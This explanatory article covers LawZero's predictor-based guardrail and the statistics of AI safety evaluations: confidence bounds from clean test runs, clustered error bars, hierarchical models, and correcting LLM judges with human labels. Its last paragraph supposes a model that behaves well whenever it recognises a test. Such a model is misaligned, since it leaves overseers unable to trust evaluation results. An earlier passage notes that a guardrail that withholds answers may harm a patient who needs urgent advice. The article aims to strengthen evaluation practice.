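Defining harm also remains a problem. The paper acknowledges that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve alignment on its own, but argues that the definition can be imperfect because it affects only the guardrail and the analysis, not the training. This protects the predictor from learning to exploit the definition, but an outside agent could still search for harmful actions that the definition misses. The guardrail also assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, which may be false for a patient who needs urgent advice.

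LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that its argument is not an absolute guarantee. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. Those exclusions matter for a guardrail, since a single honest mistake could let a dangerous action through.

*The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reports that LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and that its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that attaches to existing models. The short-term plan proposes making the guardrail by fine-tuning a model that learned to imitate people. If LawZero does this, the safety argument will not apply to the guardrail, because that argument depends on a different kind of training.

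In November 2026, LawZero's research page listed conceptual papers and an experiment in which language models detected changes to their own activations, but no test of a guardrail. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published that month, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

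## Uncertainty in safety evaluations

Anyone who relies on a guardrail, or on a model that a developer calls safe, has to decide how much to trust the tests used to evaluate it. In 2026, a doctoral student in Bayesian deep learning complained on a forum that the field neglects this problem. The student had found plenty of work on whether models can detect their own uncertainty, but almost none on whether evaluation tools can detect when their verdicts are unreliable.

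Researchers have developed statistical methods for AI evaluations, but published evaluations often don't report uncertainty. *LLM judges on trial* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) presents a statistical framework for assessing the reliability of models that grade other models, and AI evaluation is one of four topics reviewed in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025). However, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) includes a pilot study of ten alignment papers, which found that nine discussed their limitations but none cited an independent check of its main claim.

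### What a clean record shows

Suppose a model passes all of 300 independent safety tests. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 22% for a failure rate of 0.5% and 4.9% for a rate of 1%. The highest rate that $n$ clean tests leave open at 95% confidence is the one that would give a clean record 5% of the time:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

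If a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%, a rate that would produce about 10,000 failures in a million conversations. At the same confidence level, ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 tests without a failure, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a result should change someone's mind. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model's failure rate is equally likely to be a certain figure or half that figure, and then runs 520 tests, the size of the AdvBench safety benchmark. Kaur's formulas give these probabilities for the higher rate:

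| Possible failure rates | After no failures | After one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

A clean record is strong evidence of a lower failure rate when failures are fairly common, but almost none when they are rare. In the first row, even a single failure favours the lower rate, because a 1% rate would produce about five. Kaur examined eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

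Using tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones can help more than running extra tests. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts in the table's second row. An attack that works equally well on safe and unsafe models provides no evidence. The evaluator has to know both success rates, which are hard to establish for a new kind of model.

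*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests two indirect ways to estimate very low probabilities, in this case how often small models output a particular token when the inputs come from a precisely defined source. The first, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects for the search. If the search makes such an input 1,000 times more common, each hit counts as a thousandth. The second fits a distribution to the model's token scores on ordinary inputs and extends it to values that never occurred. Importance sampling did better than the second method, and both did better than plain random sampling.

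*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that when a model's probability of producing a particular token is between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, importance sampling often finds no hits and returns zero, while extrapolation tends to overestimate. The paper's own method repeatedly selects the internal states closest to producing the token and generates variations of them. If 10% of the states pass each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. In models with one to four layers, this method often performed best when over- and underestimates counted equally, but extrapolation could do better when underestimates counted more, as they usually should for a catastrophe. These methods are still far from measuring how often a large model does something harmful, partly because nobody can precisely define the distribution of real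 users' requests.

### Error bars for related questions and small samples

The limit of 1% after 300 clean tests assumes that the tests are independent. If the 300 tests were rewordings of ten prompts, and the model always passed or failed all rewordings of a prompt together, they would amount to ten tests, and the limit would be 26%.

Average scores have the same problem. For $n$ independent right-or-wrong questions with an average score of $\bar{s}$, the standard error is $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$, and a 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the average. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error for questions that come in groups:

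$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} (s_{i,c}-\bar{s})(s_{j,c}-\bar{s})}$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on question $i$ in group $c$. The added term is large when a model tends to get all the questions in a group right or all of them wrong. MGSM, a mathematics test, has 250 problems, each in ten languages. Accounting for clustering raised the standard error for an Anthropic model on this test from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled.

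Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question, since the same questions tend to be hard for both. Suppose each model's score has a standard error of 3 points and the scores have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference is 3 points if the evaluator accounts for the correlation and 4.2 points if not. A 7-point gap is clearly distinguishable from chance only with the smaller standard error.

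These formulas need a reasonable amount of data, and a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a UK AI Security Institute project, therefore proposes hierarchical Bayesian models and recommends them even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. A hierarchical model treats the success rates on different groups of tasks as draws from a common distribution, so the results for each group inform the estimates for the others. Suppose success rates vary around 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 attempts at one kind of cyberattack. The estimate for that attack is then roughly 40%, rather than the observed 60%. With 60 successes in 100 attempts, it would be about 55%.

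A range of plausible success rates is useful when a developer's safety policy depends on a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues point out that with a threshold of 25%, it would make little sense to treat a measured 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four methods and finds hierarchical models the most stable on an agent benchmark, although they are still rarely used in practice. The comparison comes with an implementation in the HiBayES software, so it is not a neutral test.

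Borrowing information also poses a risk in safety work because it can pull down the estimate for a dangerous skill that really is unusual. Luettgau and colleagues declare two models equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, but this can happen just because the model with the wider interval has had too few tests.

### False alarms from model judges

People can't read millions of outputs, so developers often use a language model to judge them. Suppose the judge correctly classifies 99% of bad outputs and 99% of good ones, and one output in 1,000 is bad. Among 100,000 outputs, it flags 99 of the 100 bad ones and 999 of the 99,900 good ones, so about nine in ten flagged outputs are good. If developers used the share of flagged outputs as the failure rate, they would get 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

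*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes the AI judges used at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. The judges flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model did not confirm 94% of them. The second model can also be wrong, so 94% is only an approximate share of false alarms. On another occasion, a vendor's upgrade to one judge cut the measured pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, with no real change in the products.

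The team rewrote many of the judges' instructions to flag only clear failures, chose a model for each judge separately, and for most judges required several runs to agree. On 2,482 synthetic cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number of confirmed failures among them rose from 24 to 43. Stricter judges might miss serious failures, so the team also tested them on 570 invented severe cases, and the judges caught all of them. But the smallest group had only 12 cases, and a perfect score on 12 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of about a quarter.

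### Correcting a judge with human labels

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can correct its raw count. Let $\hat{p}$ be the share of outputs that the judge flags, $q_1$ the share of bad outputs it flags and $q_0$ the share of good outputs it passes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction, which dates from 1978:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

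For the 99% judge, this correction turns 1.1% back into 0.1%. But if the judge passes 99.2% of good outputs and the evaluator assumes it passes 99%, the corrected failure rate is −0.1%, which is impossible. Measuring $q_0$ precisely enough for such rare failures takes thousands of human labels.

The correction may also fail to transfer between models. The correction's denominator is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports that, for one judge on biology questions, the denominator was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same correction for two models could rank the less accurate one first with high confidence. A developer who wants to show that a new model is safer than the last one therefore needs human labels for both.

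Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the two error rates separately. The judge scores everything, people label a small random sample, and the sample shows how far the judge is off on average:

$$\hat\theta = J_{\text{unlabelled}} + \left(H_{\text{labelled}} - J_{\text{labelled}}\right)$$

Here $J$ is the share of outputs that the judge flags in each group, and $H$ is the share that people flag. Suppose the judge flags 65% of the unlabelled outputs. If it flags 66 of 100 labelled outputs and people flag 53, its rate is 13 percentage points too high, so the estimate is 65 − 13 = 52%.

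*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) combined human labels with an AI judge's verdicts to estimate how many of 568 records of AI agents at work were risky. Experts had marked 52.5% of the records as risky, while the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked about 65.5%. With 100 human labels alone, the 90% confidence interval for the risky share was 16.4 percentage points wide on average. Adding the judge's verdicts narrowed it to 13.1 points with the best variant of the method, equivalent to having 157 human labels. The judge's verdicts alone gave an interval only 6.6 points wide, but its centre was about 13 points too high.

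This saving is useful but modest, and it is smaller for rare failures. If one output in 1,000 is bad, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing no bad outputs, in which case it gives no information about the failures that the judge misses.

Arawjo's simulations show that the correction is needed even when a judge agrees well with people, though researchers often skip it in that case. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". A plausible reason is that a consistent judge has little random error, so even a slight bias towards one system looks statistically significant.

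### How far to trust a judge's confidence

A judge could also state its confidence in each verdict, so that people check only the doubtful ones. Researchers used to recommend token probabilities instead. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) finds that stated confidence works better than token probabilities on recent GPT models, the only leading family that still allowed the comparison. Warning the judge that it had been overconfident and making it argue both sides before deciding helped. Prompts of this kind cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8% on checks of factual accuracy, but the same additions made older models less accurate.

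Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, recalibrated 13 judges on one kind of task and applied the result to another, in 1,176 combinations. In their main comparison, a correction fitted on the old task did harm in 34% of cases, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted to 16 labelled examples from the new task. Most of the judges were small and each test had only 24 items, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, it is better to use a few labels from the new task than a correction from an old one.

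Rare failures make this problem worse. Suppose a judge is calibrated on a test set in which half the outputs are bad, and it gives an output a 99% probability of being bad. If only one output in 1,000 is bad in real use, the same evidence justifies a probability of just 9%.

### What error bars leave out

A confidence interval shows how much a score might change with another draw of tests from the same source. It does not account for the difference between those tests and real use, which is a form of distribution shift. A model that refuses 3,000 harmful requests in single messages may still comply in the middle of a long conversation, and another 3,000 single messages would narrow the interval without revealing this. Navaie argues that no finite set of tests can settle whether a general-purpose system is safe, because its possible inputs are unlimited. Martinon and colleagues warn that a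 valid interval around a poorly chosen measure gives little information about the harm people care about.

A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 95% of them. Of 300 clean results, only about 15 show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real. The 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate in those situations is therefore 18%, rather than the 1% that 300 relevant results would give. If it recognises every test, even a million clean results provide no information about that rate. The pass rate is 100% in all these cases, so an evaluator needs other evidence of how often the model recognises a test.
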